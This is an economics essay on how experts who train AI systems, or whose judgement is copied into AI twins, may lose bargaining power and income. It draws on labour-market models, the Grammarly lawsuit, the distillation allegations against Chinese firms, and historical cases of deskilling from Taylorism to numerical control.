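For Mercor's *Contract Lawyer* project, lawyers produce "senior-level redlines" (contracts marked up with changes) and write criteria for judging an AI's contract reviews. The criteria may be worth more than the redlines, because once a lawyer has written down what a good review must contain, a program can use her list to score thousands of a model's attempts without her reading them.

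In *Unlocking human potential in the AI economy*, Foody (2025) presents it as an advantage that professionals will teach a task "once, so the agent can do it a million times", and can then move on to more valuable work. But a lawyer who is paid for every contract she reviews would be paid only once for teaching an agent to review them.

Whether one payment is enough depends on how long her work stays useful. Suppose she completes ten tasks for $2,000 each, or $20,000 in total, and they add $5,000 a year to what the AI company earns from its model. To compare the two, economists calculate the present value of the future income, which is the sum that would be worth the same today. At an interest rate of 5%, for n years:

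present value = $5,000 × (1 − 1.05⁻ⁿ) ÷ 0.05

| How long the tasks stay useful | Present value to the company | What the lawyer receives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $9,300 | $20,000 |
| 5 years | $21,600 | $20,000 |
| 10 years | $38,600 | $20,000 |

The company loses money on the deal if newer models make her tasks obsolete within about four and a half years. If she took half the income as a royalty instead of the fee, she would get about $19,300 over ten years, but only $4,600 if the tasks became obsolete after two. The fee leaves that risk with the company, which is probably better able to bear it. A royalty would also require an estimate of how much her tasks had added to the model.

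The lawyer should also consider how the model will affect the rest of her income. Suppose she could have earned $12,000 from the same hours of ordinary legal work, so the $20,000 fee leaves her $8,000 better off. If the finished model then costs her $3,000 a year in lost clients for ten years, that loss has a present value of $23,200. If the company couldn't build the model without her, she would need at least $35,200 to break even, so $20,000 would be too little. If hundreds of other lawyers could write the same tasks, she will lose the clients whether or not she takes the job, so taking it still leaves her $8,000 better off.

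### The Codifier's Curse

The economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu describe a trap of this kind in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* and call it the Codifier's Curse. Each expert gains by selling her know-how, but experts as a group lose the scarcity that made it valuable. In their model, the stock of recorded knowledge grows in two ways:

growth in recorded knowledge = δ × existing knowledge × research time + β × time experts spend on judgement

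The first part is ordinary research, and δ is its productivity. The second is "tacit extraction", and β, the capture rate, is how much of an expert's work digital systems record. If nobody keeps a lawyer's corrections to an AI's contract review, β is zero, but if the software logs them, she is training the AI as the customer-support worker trained her assistant, even if she never signs up with a company like Mercor.

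An expert's unusual cases are the most useful ones to record. People pay her mainly to solve problems that a standard model can't handle, but once software has stored her solution to one, the next model can learn from it.

Experts could keep their know-how scarce by refusing to sell it, but Catalini and his colleagues argue that know-how is rarely unique to one person, so if one expert refuses, a competitor will take the money. They compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others, whatever the others do, even though all of them would be better off if they cooperated.

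The lawyer's case would be a true prisoner's dilemma if the company needed tasks from a hundred lawyers and each contribution cost every lawyer $232 in future income. Whatever the others did, a lawyer who sold would gain $8,000 and lose only $232 as a result. They would all sell, and each would end up $15,200 worse off than if nobody had.

The incentives are different if one lawyer's tasks are enough to build the model. If all the others refuse, a lawyer would gain $8,000 by selling but lose $23,200 in future income, so she would refuse too, and the group could in principle hold out. But a lawyer two years from retirement would lose only $5,600, so she would sell, and the rest would then have no reason to refuse. A profession that includes people about to retire, change careers or run out of money will find it hard to hold out without an agreement.

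The argument also depends on recorded knowledge staying useful. In the paper's equations, human experience fades unless people keep practising, but recorded knowledge doesn't fade. Where fraud or the law changes quickly, old examples lose value and experts have new ones to sell. The paper also assumes that experts can't coordinate because the market is global. Actors have set minimum terms for some digital copies, though a union that covers one country would find it harder to control a market for written examples. The paper's claim that the automation of experts will proceed "inevitably" is therefore too strong.

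Pay rates don't yet show whether selling their judgement weakens experts' bargaining power. Musen's workers took a pay cut of nearly a quarter, but Mercor attributed this to a change in the project's scope, and work at $21 an hour probably didn't require rare expertise. Rates of $400 suggest that AI companies still can't get some kinds of judgement more cheaply. Mercor expects more business and plans to open an office in Asia next year and find clients among Chinese AI developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

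High rates could also hide the curse, because AI companies need rarer experts as models learn the easier parts of a profession. The best rates can then rise while most lawyers lose work. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, found specialists earning $100 an hour or more, but also found worries about job security. A better test would track the ordinary earnings of people in each field after models had learned from it.

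### Renting out a twin

An expert who owns an AI copy of her judgement can charge for each use instead of a single fee. By 2025, the motivational speaker Tony Robbins and the dating coach Matthew Hussey were selling access to chatbots based on their advice. A claims assessor could in principle license a copy to several insurers, if she built it without using her employer's files.

Employees are less likely to own their digital twins. Bloor Research's *Digital twinning* reports that standard employment contracts don't mention the subject and that none of the human resources directors interviewed felt ready to deal with it. In its hypothetical example, a sales director trains an AI to pitch to customers in the director's style and then leaves, while the AI goes on closing deals worth millions for five years. Bloor Research advises employees to demand a right to opt out, or royalties.

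A royalty would give the sales director an income from the twin but not ownership of it. The employer would still decide where to use the twin and when to replace it with something cheaper, and the royalty would end once the twin was replaced.

Start-ups that make twins may also prefer employers as customers. Twin1 builds twins of individual knowledge workers and connects each twin to the worker's email, chat and documents. It has raised $20 million, and its customers include the law firms Linklaters, Orrick and Dechert, according to *Twin1 AI Raised $20M to Clone Your Best Workers* (Ellison, 2026), an article on a news site that appears to be AI-written. Customers say the twins automate 30–50% of their communications work. That work may not involve much legal judgement, since telling a client about a delay requires less than deciding whether to settle a case.

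Orrick has also invested in Twin1, so the firm can profit from the start-up's growth as well as from the twins' work. If the firm can run a lawyer's twin without her, she faces the risk in Wu and Sundararajan's model that the twin becomes good enough to replace her.

### When one expert can serve everyone

An adviser who owns her AI twin still has to compete with other advisers' twins. In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen explained why a few people in some professions earn far more than others who are almost as good. Lesser talent is a poor substitute for greater talent. For example, hearing several mediocre singers doesn't add up to hearing one great one. A performer can also reach a larger audience with little extra effort. When both are true, the best performers can serve most of the market, and small differences in talent produce large differences in income.

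Advice in person satisfies only the first condition, because an adviser has limited hours. A good twin would satisfy both. Suppose 10,000 people want financial advice, and each values the best adviser's advice at $500 and the second best's at $450. Each adviser can see 200 people a year. Both have more potential clients than they can see, so the best adviser charges the full $500 and earns $100,000 a year, and the second best charges $450 and earns $90,000.

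Now both rent out twins that are as good as they are and cost nothing to run. The second-best adviser would cut her price almost to zero rather than lose all her clients. The best adviser can then charge $50, the difference in quality, and keep everyone:

| | In person | With twins |
|---|---|---|
| Best adviser's income | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Second-best adviser's income | $90,000 | 0 |
| Clients' gain after paying | 0 | $4.5 million |

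Clients gain most, because 10,000 of them now get advice worth $500 for $50. The second-best adviser loses all her business, although she is only 10% worse than her rival. The best adviser gains only because the market is large. With 1,000 clients instead of 10,000, she would earn $50,000, half of what she earned in person. She might prefer a world without twins, but she can't go back to charging $500 once her rival has one.

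The second-best adviser does badly in the example because every client wants the same thing. In practice, some clients would pay more for someone who understands their local tax law or speaks their language, so a middling expert with an unusual specialism could do better than a slightly more talented generalist. Real twins are also worse than their owners at many things, which leaves some demand for advice in person.

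Clients often can't tell which adviser is best, and may choose the one they have heard of. The largest gains could then go to the most famous experts instead of the most talented, and a company could profit from a famous name even if the advice were poor.

### Expert Review

Grammarly, a program that corrects writing, launched a feature called "Expert Review" in August 2025. When a user pasted in a draft, AI-generated suggestions appeared under the names of well-known writers, including Stephen King, Kara Swisher and the late Carl Sagan, according to Authors Guild's *Authors Are Suing Grammarly*. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities* reports that the list also included much less famous academics, and that nobody on it appears to have given permission. Grammarly offered the feature to paying users, and FindLaw mentions a price of $12 a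 month.

The journalist Julia Angwin filed a proposed class action against Grammarly's parent company, Superhuman, in a New York federal court on 11 March 2026. Angwin alleges that the company used hundreds of people's names without consent, and used their published work to "craft writing advice that these experts did not give" (*Grammarly Lawsuit Alleges Software Uses Names of Journalists, Authors*). Grammarly withdrew the writing-advice feature the same day, according to Gizmodo.

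Superhuman's defence was that it referred to the experts "because their published works are publicly available", according to thehuman2ai's *Grammarly faces class action over AI expert review feature* (2026), which summarises TechCrunch's reporting. That might explain how a model could learn from their work, but not why the company needed their names. A user who only wanted clearer sentences could have taken the same suggestions from an anonymous editor, but the experts' names suggested that the advice was worth having.

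In *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over "Expert Review" AI Feature* (2026), Angwin says the edits attributed to her "were making the sentences worse, more complex". If that was typical, Grammarly was using the experts' reputations without having copied much of their judgement. An expert in that position earns nothing from the advice, and readers may blame her for it.

### A style without its author's name

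Researchers have also tested the reverse, a good imitation with no name attached. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested whether AI could write in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. The AI competed against 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing, who received $75 for each passage of up to 450 words.

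The writers and three general AI models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, worked from the same instructions. These contained 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style, and details of what should happen in the passage. The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors:

1. They bought the author's complete works as e-books and split them into passages of 250 to 650 words.
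2. GPT-4o described what happened in each passage.
3. They trained the copy to produce the author's passage from its description.
4. They gave the trained copy a description of a passage that they had kept out of the training, and it wrote its own version.

The MFA writers and 516 college-educated readers then chose between human and AI passages without knowing which was which. For style, they also saw the author's original. The table shows how often they chose the AI. (The first row is a conversion from the odds ratios in the study.)

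| | MFA readers: style | MFA readers: quality | General readers: style | General readers: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General AI model with instructions | 29% | 27% | 51% | 57% |
| AI fine-tuned on the author | 74% | 58% | 80% | 70% |

Trained readers strongly preferred the human passages until the AI was fine-tuned on the author's books. General readers thought the AI wrote slightly better even before that. Fine-tuning also removed most of the clichés that gave the AI away, and a leading detector then caught only 3% of the AI passages, down from 97%.

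The fine-tuned models beat other imitators, not the authors themselves. They were also trained on an author's complete works, while the MFA writers had 20 samples. Every competitor received an outline of the original passage, so the author had already decided what should happen in it. The study shows that AI can copy how an author writes, but it doesn't test whether AI can choose what is worth writing about, which is a large part of an author's taste. The models are now at least two generations out of date, and newer ones might need less training to do as well.

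Training a model on one author and generating 100,000 words, the length of a novel, cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81. The MFA writers would have charged $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 covers only computing, and somebody would still have to plan the book and make the raw text publishable. Even if that took $10,000 of an editor's time, the book would cost less than half of what the writers would have charged.

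Copyright protects an author's words but not their style. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that fine-tuning a model on one author's books to imitate that author should still count as infringement, because the company has to copy the books first and the results compete with them. In Kadrey v. Meta, a suit by 13 authors, Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta but accepted that large numbers of AI-generated books could reduce sales of human-written ones. Chhabria expected famous authors with loyal readers to be fairly safe and unknown ones to suffer most. Chakrabarty and colleagues think famous authors are at risk too, because readers in their study liked the imitations of distinctive voices.

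### What a name adds

Readers in the experiment didn't know who had written what, so their choices can't show how much an author's name is worth. Chakrabarty and colleagues say a separate experiment would be needed to find out whether people still prefer the AI's writing when they know an AI wrote it. They also point out that a low enough price might win readers over anyway. Suppose a reader would pay up to $15 for a new novel by a favourite author, but only $9 for an AI imitation. If the imitation costs $2, buying it leaves the reader $7 better off, so the author can charge at most $8 for the novel, down from $15, even though the reader still values it $6 more than the imitation.

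In professional work, a name also identifies who is responsible to the client. A lawyer who signs an opinion may have to pay for a mistake, which an AI copy of her can't do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that more of the income from expert work will go to people and companies that check AI's output and insure it against failure. On that view, an expert could license a copy of her judgement, so that her advice is no longer scarce, and still charge for taking responsibility for it.

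An expert can sell many copies of her advice more easily than she can take responsibility for them all. Suppose the claims assessor rents out her twin to decide 10,000 claims a year and agrees to pay for its mistakes. If it gets 1% of them wrong and each mistake costs $2,000, she owes $200,000, so she has to charge more than $20 a claim to earn anything. She could reduce that amount by checking the riskiest claims herself, but she has no more working hours than before she built the twin. An insurance company could take on the risk instead, but it would want a share of what the twin earns.

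## Whether the tool's owner keeps the gain, and for how long

An assessor who rents out an AI copy of her judgement can charge a good price only while insurers can't get the same judgement for less elsewhere. The same limit applies to an employer or AI company that owns a copy. Experts can therefore lose much of their income to a copy without its owner making much money.

### One owner, several owners, or a free copy

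Suppose there are only just enough independent assessors to handle all the difficult claims, so they can charge $50 a claim. They could earn $30 doing other work in the time a claim takes. Then someone builds an AI model that copies their judgement, performs as well as they do and costs $5 a claim to run.

If one company owns the only copy, it can charge just under $30. At any higher price the assessors would undercut it, because they would still earn more than they could elsewhere. If several companies own copies, they undercut one another, perhaps to $12. If anyone can download a copy, insurers pay only the $5 it costs to run. The table shows what each side gains or loses per claim, compared with the time before the copy:

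| | Price | Assessors | Owners | Insurers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | $30 | −$20 | +$25 | +$20 |
| Several competing owners | $12 | −$20 | +$7 | +$38 |
| Anyone can use it | $5 | −$20 | 0 | +$45 |

The assessors lose $20 in every case, because they move from claims at $50 to other work at $30. As the tool's price falls towards its running cost, the owners' $25 gain moves to the insurers. If the insurers compete for customers, most of that gain goes to motorists through lower premiums.

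These figures leave out the cost of building the copy. Suppose there are 100,000 difficult claims a year, and each owner spends $500,000 a year building its copy and keeping it up to date. At $12 a claim, the owners together earn $700,000 above their running costs, which covers that spending for one owner but not two. Owners would drop out until only one was left, and it could then raise its price. Competition may therefore leave the price well above $5, unless somebody gives a good copy away.

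An employer that uses its copy only on its own claims can keep the whole $45 while it is the only insurer with a copy. Its rivals still pay $50 a claim and set their premiums accordingly, so it can charge the same premiums. The assessors lose little at this stage, because the other insurers still need them. Once every insurer has a copy, the assessors lose their $20, and competition for customers pushes premiums down until the first insurer has lost its $45. An employer may therefore gain most from its copy during the period when experts as a group lose least.

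### Why the profits might last

Tholen argues that the owners of AI can keep their gains as "rent" because they control access to something scarce. "Rent" here means income from owning or controlling a scarce asset with little or no competition, not a worker's pay above her next-best job. Tholen describes three barriers that keep competitors out. Only a few companies can afford the computing power and data needed to train the leading models, and one company, Nvidia, makes more than 80% of high-performance AI chips. AI companies also charge for access to their models instead of selling them, so customers build their own systems around one supplier and switching is expensive. Finally, the companies keep their largest models and training data private.

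A supplier with many rivals can still charge a high price if switching is expensive for its customers. Suppose an insurer with 10,000 difficult claims a year would have to spend $300,000 to move its records and software to another supplier. Spread over five years, that is $6 a claim, so if a rival charges $5, the present supplier can charge almost $11.

Tholen doesn't expect every AI company to profit in this way. The tools that people use at work face strong competition, and Tholen expects the gains to go to the owners of the cloud platforms, proprietary models and chips that those tools run on. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic charge their users but also pay for computing, and many companies in their position lose money. Tholen adds that cheap, interchangeable models weaken workers' bargaining position more than expensive ones do. The assessors in the table have other work, which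 limits their loss to $20. An expert who bargains with an employer would lose more as copies got cheaper, because each fall in price improves the employer's outside option.

Some Marxist economists object to this use of the word "rent". Maher and Aquanno argue that real rent should show up as returns persistently above the average, and that even the leading technology companies don't earn them. Tholen replies that the theory is about how AI companies get their income, not about whether their profits are unusually high. On that reading, the theory survives the objection but is weaker evidence that owners keep the gain, because an owner that earns only an ordinary return has passed the rest of the gain on to its customers or suppliers.

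### How rivals catch up

A rival fund can download the open-weight model that Bridgewater started from, but not the investors' labels that Bridgewater trained it on. If an owner rents out its trained model, though, a rival may not need the labels, because it could train its own model on the rented model's answers, a method called distillation. At $12 a claim, a rival could buy the claims model's answers on 50,000 claims for $600,000 and train on those. Paying assessors $50 a claim for the same number of decisions would cost $2.5 million. The owner then has the same problem as the expert it copied, because others can learn from the answers it sells.

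In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that these companies collected billions of tokens (words and parts of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, partly through resellers that hid who was using the models. The agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate, but say these companies broke the American companies' terms of use and greatly reduced the time and money needed to train their own models.

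Some of the abilities allegedly copied are close to professional expertise. The agencies' lists include legal specialisation for DeepSeek and customer service dialogue for Alibaba. However, the agencies also say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both models came out later.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. It described distillation as a common, neutral technique, said some American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, had not read the reports but credited China's progress to self-reliance (Global Times, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*, 2026).

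It is less clear how much distillation has helped. The American agencies call it the core of these companies' development strategy, which is hard to reconcile with Mao's explanation. The two governments disagree about whether the companies did anything wrong, but both describe distillation as a way to train models more efficiently. More efficient training is enough to make it harder for the owner of a copy to keep its price high.

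Owners can defend their tools against distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise AI companies to look for suspicious patterns of use and to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect it, much as the "anti-distillation" skill rewrites an employee's documents. But if the system wrongly flagged an honest insurer, that insurer would get worse decisions without knowing it.

Past innovations suggest that owners rarely keep much of the gain. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, William Nordhaus (2004) estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations to society between 1948 and 2001. They captured around 7% at first, but their extra profits faded by about 20% a year while the benefits to everyone else continued. Nordhaus inferred these averages from profits and productivity across most of the American economy, so a few innovators could have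 kept far more. Tholen's barriers suggest that the owners of AI could be among them.

### Which owners have something rivals can't copy

Employers have knowledge that applies only to their own business. Catrinescu gives the examples of a company's regulator's habits and the reasons for a 2019 decision. The main version of Catrinescu's model assumes that AI vendors can't learn 40% of a company's work from other companies, though nobody has measured this share. Such knowledge is hard for rivals to copy but also of little use to them, so the employer can't sell it and can only use it to spend less on its own experts.

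Many employers don't collect this gain. Catrinescu believes that most companies discard the corrections their senior staff make to AI output, though this impression comes from the systems Catrinescu has seen, not from a survey. A company can also make its knowledge less distinctive by adopting an AI vendor's standard way of working.

An AI company learns from many customers at once, but so do its rivals. Its most private asset may be the record of what happened after its model answered. A rival can train its own model to copy the claims model's decisions, but it can't see which decisions assessors later overruled. The AI company has this record only if its customers' contracts allow it to keep their corrections, and large insurers may not agree to that.

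A data broker such as Mercor is probably in the weakest position of the three. It knows which experts are good and can find them quickly, but other platforms can recruit the same kinds of people. Once it hands over its experts' examples, its client has the judgement they contain. The broker could sell the same examples to several AI companies if its contracts allowed, but each would pay less for something its competitors also had.

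If Tholen is right, the companies with the most secure position may not own a copy of any expert's judgement. Suppose every insurer can download the claims model for free, but all of them depend on one cloud provider to run it. If the provider raises its charge from $5 to $15 a claim, it takes $10 of the insurers' $45, even though it never recorded an assessor.

### How long a copy stays useful

Even without rivals, a copy loses value as the work changes. New cars need different repairs, courts reinterpret policies and fraudsters change their methods. Catrinescu assumes that 3% of the work AI has learned to do goes out of date each year, which would make half of it obsolete after about 23 years. The only measurement Catrinescu offers, as an upper limit, is that the skills requested in the average American job changed by 37% between 2016 and 2021. If a copy aged that fast, half of it would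 be obsolete after seven and a half years.

The vendor can keep learning, but in the model it never covers everything. Each year it learns 10% of the work it could cover but doesn't yet, while 3% of what it already covers goes out of date. Its coverage stops growing when the two balance:

share covered = learning rate ÷ (learning rate + renewal rate) = 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.03) = 77%

If work changed twice as fast, the vendor would cover about 63%. The rest would still need people.

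An expert can also regain some bargaining power as the AI copy of her judgement ages. In the wage model of Cullen and colleagues, an assessor who produces 100 and has a bargaining weight of 0.5 earns 20 when the copy is worth 60. If the copy's value falls to 40, she earns 30. Updating it would cut her pay back to 20, so she has reason to ask for at least 10 a year before she helps.

An expert can't get paid for updating the AI copy of her judgement if several colleagues could update it equally well. She may also update it without any negotiation if she works through the software and it records her corrections. The copy's ageing therefore helps her most when her new knowledge is rare and she has to pass it on deliberately. Her employer can then end up rehiring her every few years, as in Wu and Sundararajan's model of digital twins.

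Experts who rely on AI may lose some of the skill needed to update it. Catrinescu cites a 2025 study in which Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish clinics that began using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies, all done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the clinics introduced AI to 22.4% in the three months after. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the study wasn't a randomised experiment, and it was too short to show whether the doctors would have regained their skill once they noticed they were missing growths.

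AI vendors may also run short of new examples. Programmers used to post more than 200,000 questions a month on Stack Overflow, a public forum whose answers helped train early AI models. By July 2026 they were posting about 1,400. The decline began before ChatGPT's release but became much steeper afterwards, as people asked AI instead. Vendors can still learn from their users and from experts they pay, but a larger share of the new know-how they get may now come from private records.

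### Where the next experts come from

AI copies of expert judgement depend on people whose judgement is up to date, and most experts started out doing junior work. Employers have already been hiring fewer young people in the jobs most exposed to AI. Two economic models show what could happen if this continues.

In Ide (2025), *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, novices do routine tasks for experts and pick up their tacit knowledge by working alongside them. If machines take over some of these tasks, output rises at once, but the next generation learns less. Ide estimates the effect on annual growth, in percentage points, as:

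fall in growth = 100 × (1 + g) × [1 − (1 − a × x^(1/θ))^(θ/T)]

Here g is growth before automation, a is the share of entry-level tasks automated, and x is the share of growth that comes from passing on tacit knowledge. θ measures how widely experts differ in skill. People spend T years as novices and then T years as experts. Ide sets g at 2%, x at 65%, θ at 0.5 and T at 20.

| Entry-level tasks automated | Fall in annual growth | Output after 10 years | Output after 100 years |
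|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 0.05 points | 0.7–1.2% higher | 3.3–3.8% lower |
| 30% | about 0.35 points | 7–11.7% higher | 16.3–19.8% lower |

(The last two columns compare output with what it would have been without the automation.)

Ide calls these back-of-the-envelope calculations. They leave out any new junior jobs that AI creates and any innovations it makes possible. In the 30% case, AI would need to add only 0.35 percentage points to annual growth through innovation to cancel the slowdown.

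In a later version of the model, this can happen even if novices keep their jobs. The best experts take on fewer novices, so more of them learn from less skilled people. Novices might want to pay for a place with a top expert, but they have no savings and their wages can't fall below zero. The top expert therefore doesn't take full account of the training's value, and may choose a machine even when the long-run loss is greater than the immediate gain. The result can reverse if machines save experts so much time that they run more projects and take on more novices.

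Catrinescu models a single company, where people become experts by doing difficult work without AI. In the main scenario, by 2035 the company produces new senior staff at 36% of its 2022 rate. Turning an average junior into a senior would take nine years of practice without AI, up from five. From 2032 the company has fewer seniors than it needs, but this has little effect on output at first. The company leaves 1.5% of its work undone in 2035 and 9% in 2050.

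For a team that started with ten seniors and fourteen juniors, the company saves €367,000 a year by 2035 and loses work worth only €26,000. A manager who looks three years ahead has little reason to change course. Almost all of the fall in training comes from juniors relying on AI, and very little from AI taking over the difficult work. If the company gave juniors a fifth of the work that AI can't do and made them do it unaided, it would train seniors at 59% of the old rate and lose about 4% of its output each year to the juniors' mistakes.

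These results depend on Catrinescu's guesses about the vendor's learning rate, the rate at which work changes and the share of knowledge that is specific to one company. The model also holds wages fixed, although a shortage of senior workers would normally raise their pay. The experts who remained could then charge more to update a copy, and its owner would keep less of the gain.

People may also be less willing to become experts if they expect an AI copy of their judgement to end their pay premium early. Catrinescu estimates that producing an expert in the Netherlands costs €433,000, and that the worker bears 93% of this through study, lost earnings and unpaid learning over twenty years. Much of that figure is the value assigned to spare time rather than money anyone pays.

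Some employers are already trying to protect their supply of senior staff. According to Catrinescu, IBM announced that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, partly for this reason. The design of the tools can also affect how much people learn. Catrinescu cites an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students, in which those who had practised with an ordinary AI assistant scored 17% lower in a later exam without it than students who had never had one. Students whose assistant withheld the answers and made them work through the problems did no worse than those who had never had one.

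### Learning from outcomes instead of experts

A shortage of experts would matter much less if AI systems could learn without them. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. It won all 100 games against an earlier version that had learned partly from experts. The rules of Go determine who wins, so the result of each game gave feedback on the system's judgement without a human assessor.

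Catrinescu accepts that systems can generate their own practice where results are easy to check, but not where feedback is slow and ambiguous. Much expert work falls between the two. An insurer could investigate 2,000 randomly chosen claims each year, including some that its model would have paid without question. At $400 each, the investigations would cost $800,000, or $8 a claim spread over 100,000 claims. That is much less than the $50 a claim it used to pay assessors, and the investigations might expose kinds of fraud that no assessor had noticed. The insurer would still need skilled investigators, and they would miss some frauds too. An investment fund would find this kind of checking harder because its results take years.

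If learning from outcomes worked, assessors could no longer charge for keeping the claims model up to date. Some owners would also gain an asset that is hard to copy, because a rival that distilled the model would get its decisions but not the results of the investigations. An insurer with a million claims a year would discover a new type of fraud sooner than one with ten thousand, and could keep that lead unless the smaller insurers pooled their records.

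## What happened when earlier skills were written down or recorded

Most employers still have to get know-how from the people who have it, although an insurer whose claims model learned from the results of investigations would need less from its assessors. Employers were trying to capture know-how long before AI, and some of these attempts are old enough to show how skilled workers fared over decades. The cases differ in what the employer captured, who owned the record, whether the work could go on without the skilled worker, and what happened to pay and control.

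### Taylor's rules and formulas

Frederick Winslow Taylor set out the best-known plan for recording workers' skills in *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911). A factory with 500 to 1,000 workers might contain twenty or thirty trades, and people learned each trade by word of mouth or by watching others. Taylor thought workers did each part of a job in fifty or a hundred ways, one of which was better than the rest. He called tradesmen's "traditional knowledge" their main asset and admitted that managers lacked much of it.

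Frederick Taylor wanted managers to collect workers' knowledge and reduce it to "rules, laws, and formulae". One man did the job while another timed each movement with a stopwatch. Managers then picked the best method and taught it to everyone. The record belonged to the employer, and a less experienced worker could follow it.

Taylor understood why workers might not help. Suppose a man earns 10 cents a piece and makes 20 pieces a day, or $2. If he finds a way to make 30, he earns $3, until his employer notices and cuts the rate to 7 cents. He then makes 30 pieces for $2.10. After two or three such cuts, Taylor wrote, workers deliberately slowed down, which he called "soldiering". He also expected a workman who discovered a better method to keep it secret so he could keep earning more than the others. The experts in Cullen and colleagues' model hold back for much the same reason.

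Taylor's answer was to pay people more. He wrote that at least 50,000 American workers worked under his system, earning 30% to 100% more than similar men nearby, and that output per man had doubled on average. By these figures, most employers paid less for the labour in each piece. If output doubles and pay rises by 30%, the labour cost of each piece falls by 35% (1.3 ÷ 2 = 0.65). It stays the same only if pay doubles too.

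These figures come from a man who made his living advising companies on the system. He also claimed that it had never led to a strike, but Sarah O'Connor writes in The Straits Times that strikes broke out where employers introduced his methods. In August 1911, moulders at the US Army's arsenal in Watertown, Massachusetts, walked out after the arsenal dismissed one of them for refusing to work under a stopwatch. Congress later barred time studies at army arsenals.

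Taylor developed his ideas in machine shops, where managers never gained all the control he wanted. *Social Choice in Machine Design* (Noble, 1979) recounts that when the sociologist Donald Roy took a job in one in the 1940s, he saw a superintendent demand 25 or 30 parts by eleven o'clock, and the machinists laughed. Michael Burawoy studied the same shop thirty years later and concluded that managers still couldn't dictate the pace of work, because only the machinists could make good parts on the machines.

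### Braverman and the deskilling debate

Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, put Taylor at the centre of *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). In his account, managers first collect what workers know, then move the planning into an office, and then use their monopoly of that knowledge to control each step of the work. He called this the separation of conception from execution. The people who carry out the work need less training, so they are cheaper and easier to replace. A claims assessor who spends her days approving a model's recommendations would be an example of this separation, even if her pay hadn't yet changed.

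Nineteenth-century factories partly fit this description. In *De-skilling*, Atack, Margo and Rhode (2023) summarise the long-standing view of American economic historians that semi-skilled operatives, unskilled workers and a smaller number of mechanics replaced craft workers. In operations that can be compared before and after mechanisation, the work shifted markedly towards less skilled people.

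The trend across whole economies is less clear. According to Naked Capitalism's *Deskilling Among Manufacturing Production Workers* (2019), recent research on rich countries has found more upskilling than deskilling. But the US result changes when researchers look only at workers without a college degree, who are closer to the people Braverman wrote about. Both findings can be true if the new skilled jobs go to people other than those whose craft lost its value.

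Critics also objected that Braverman assumed managers' plans had worked. Noble, who shared much of Braverman's outlook, made this criticism of his account of automatic machine tools, which turned out to need more skill than managers had hoped.

### Two ways to automate a machine tool

Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut metal to shape. In 1946 and 1947, General Electric, Gisholt and a few smaller American companies developed record-playback, a way to automate these tools. A machinist made the first part by hand while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements. Playing back the tape made the machine repeat those movements and produce copies of the part.

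Numerical control did not require a machinist to demonstrate the work. A programmer worked from the engineer's drawing, calculated the path of the cutting tool, and turned it into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated the first numerically controlled machine in 1952.

The company owned the tape in both systems, but with record-playback it still needed a skilled machinist for each new part. With numerical control, an office worker could in principle write the program and someone paid less than a machinist could load the machine.

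Industry adopted numerical control over record-playback, and Noble argues that managers' desire for control was an important reason. One person at a record-playback demonstration reportedly said, "Give us something that will do what we say, not what we do." A GE engineer who had worked on both systems told Noble that recording left the machinist in charge of speed and output, while numerical control put management in charge. GE had started its project soon after the largest strike in its history, which machinists led.

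There were also technical and financial reasons to choose numerical control over record-playback. The US Air Force wanted aircraft parts with shapes too complex for record-playback, and numerical control promised bigger savings on the templates and fixtures that guide a cut. The military spent at least $62 million on developing and spreading numerical control between 1949 and 1959, and paid for more than 100 machines in its contractors' factories. In his longer history, *Forces of Production* (1984), Noble accepts that record-playback had technical shortcomings at first. The book had a "distinctly polarized reception", according to the Society for the History of Technology. Noble's interviews are good evidence that some managers wanted control, but so much public money went to numerical control that it is hard to say how much this motive affected the outcome.

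Wu and Sundararajan compare AI twins to recorded machine tools and say that such recordings laid the foundations for computer control. In Noble's history, however, numerical control was a rival that displaced recording. The difference matters for AI because a company whose AI twin can only repeat the kinds of decision an expert has already made still needs the expert for anything new, just as it needed the machinist who made the recordings.

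Evidence on pay is limited. Noble cites a 1968 study of British factories by Erik Christiansen, who found that machinists kept their usual pay scale and control of the whole process only where the factory used record-playback or a simple plugboard. However, Christiansen found only six record-playback machines.

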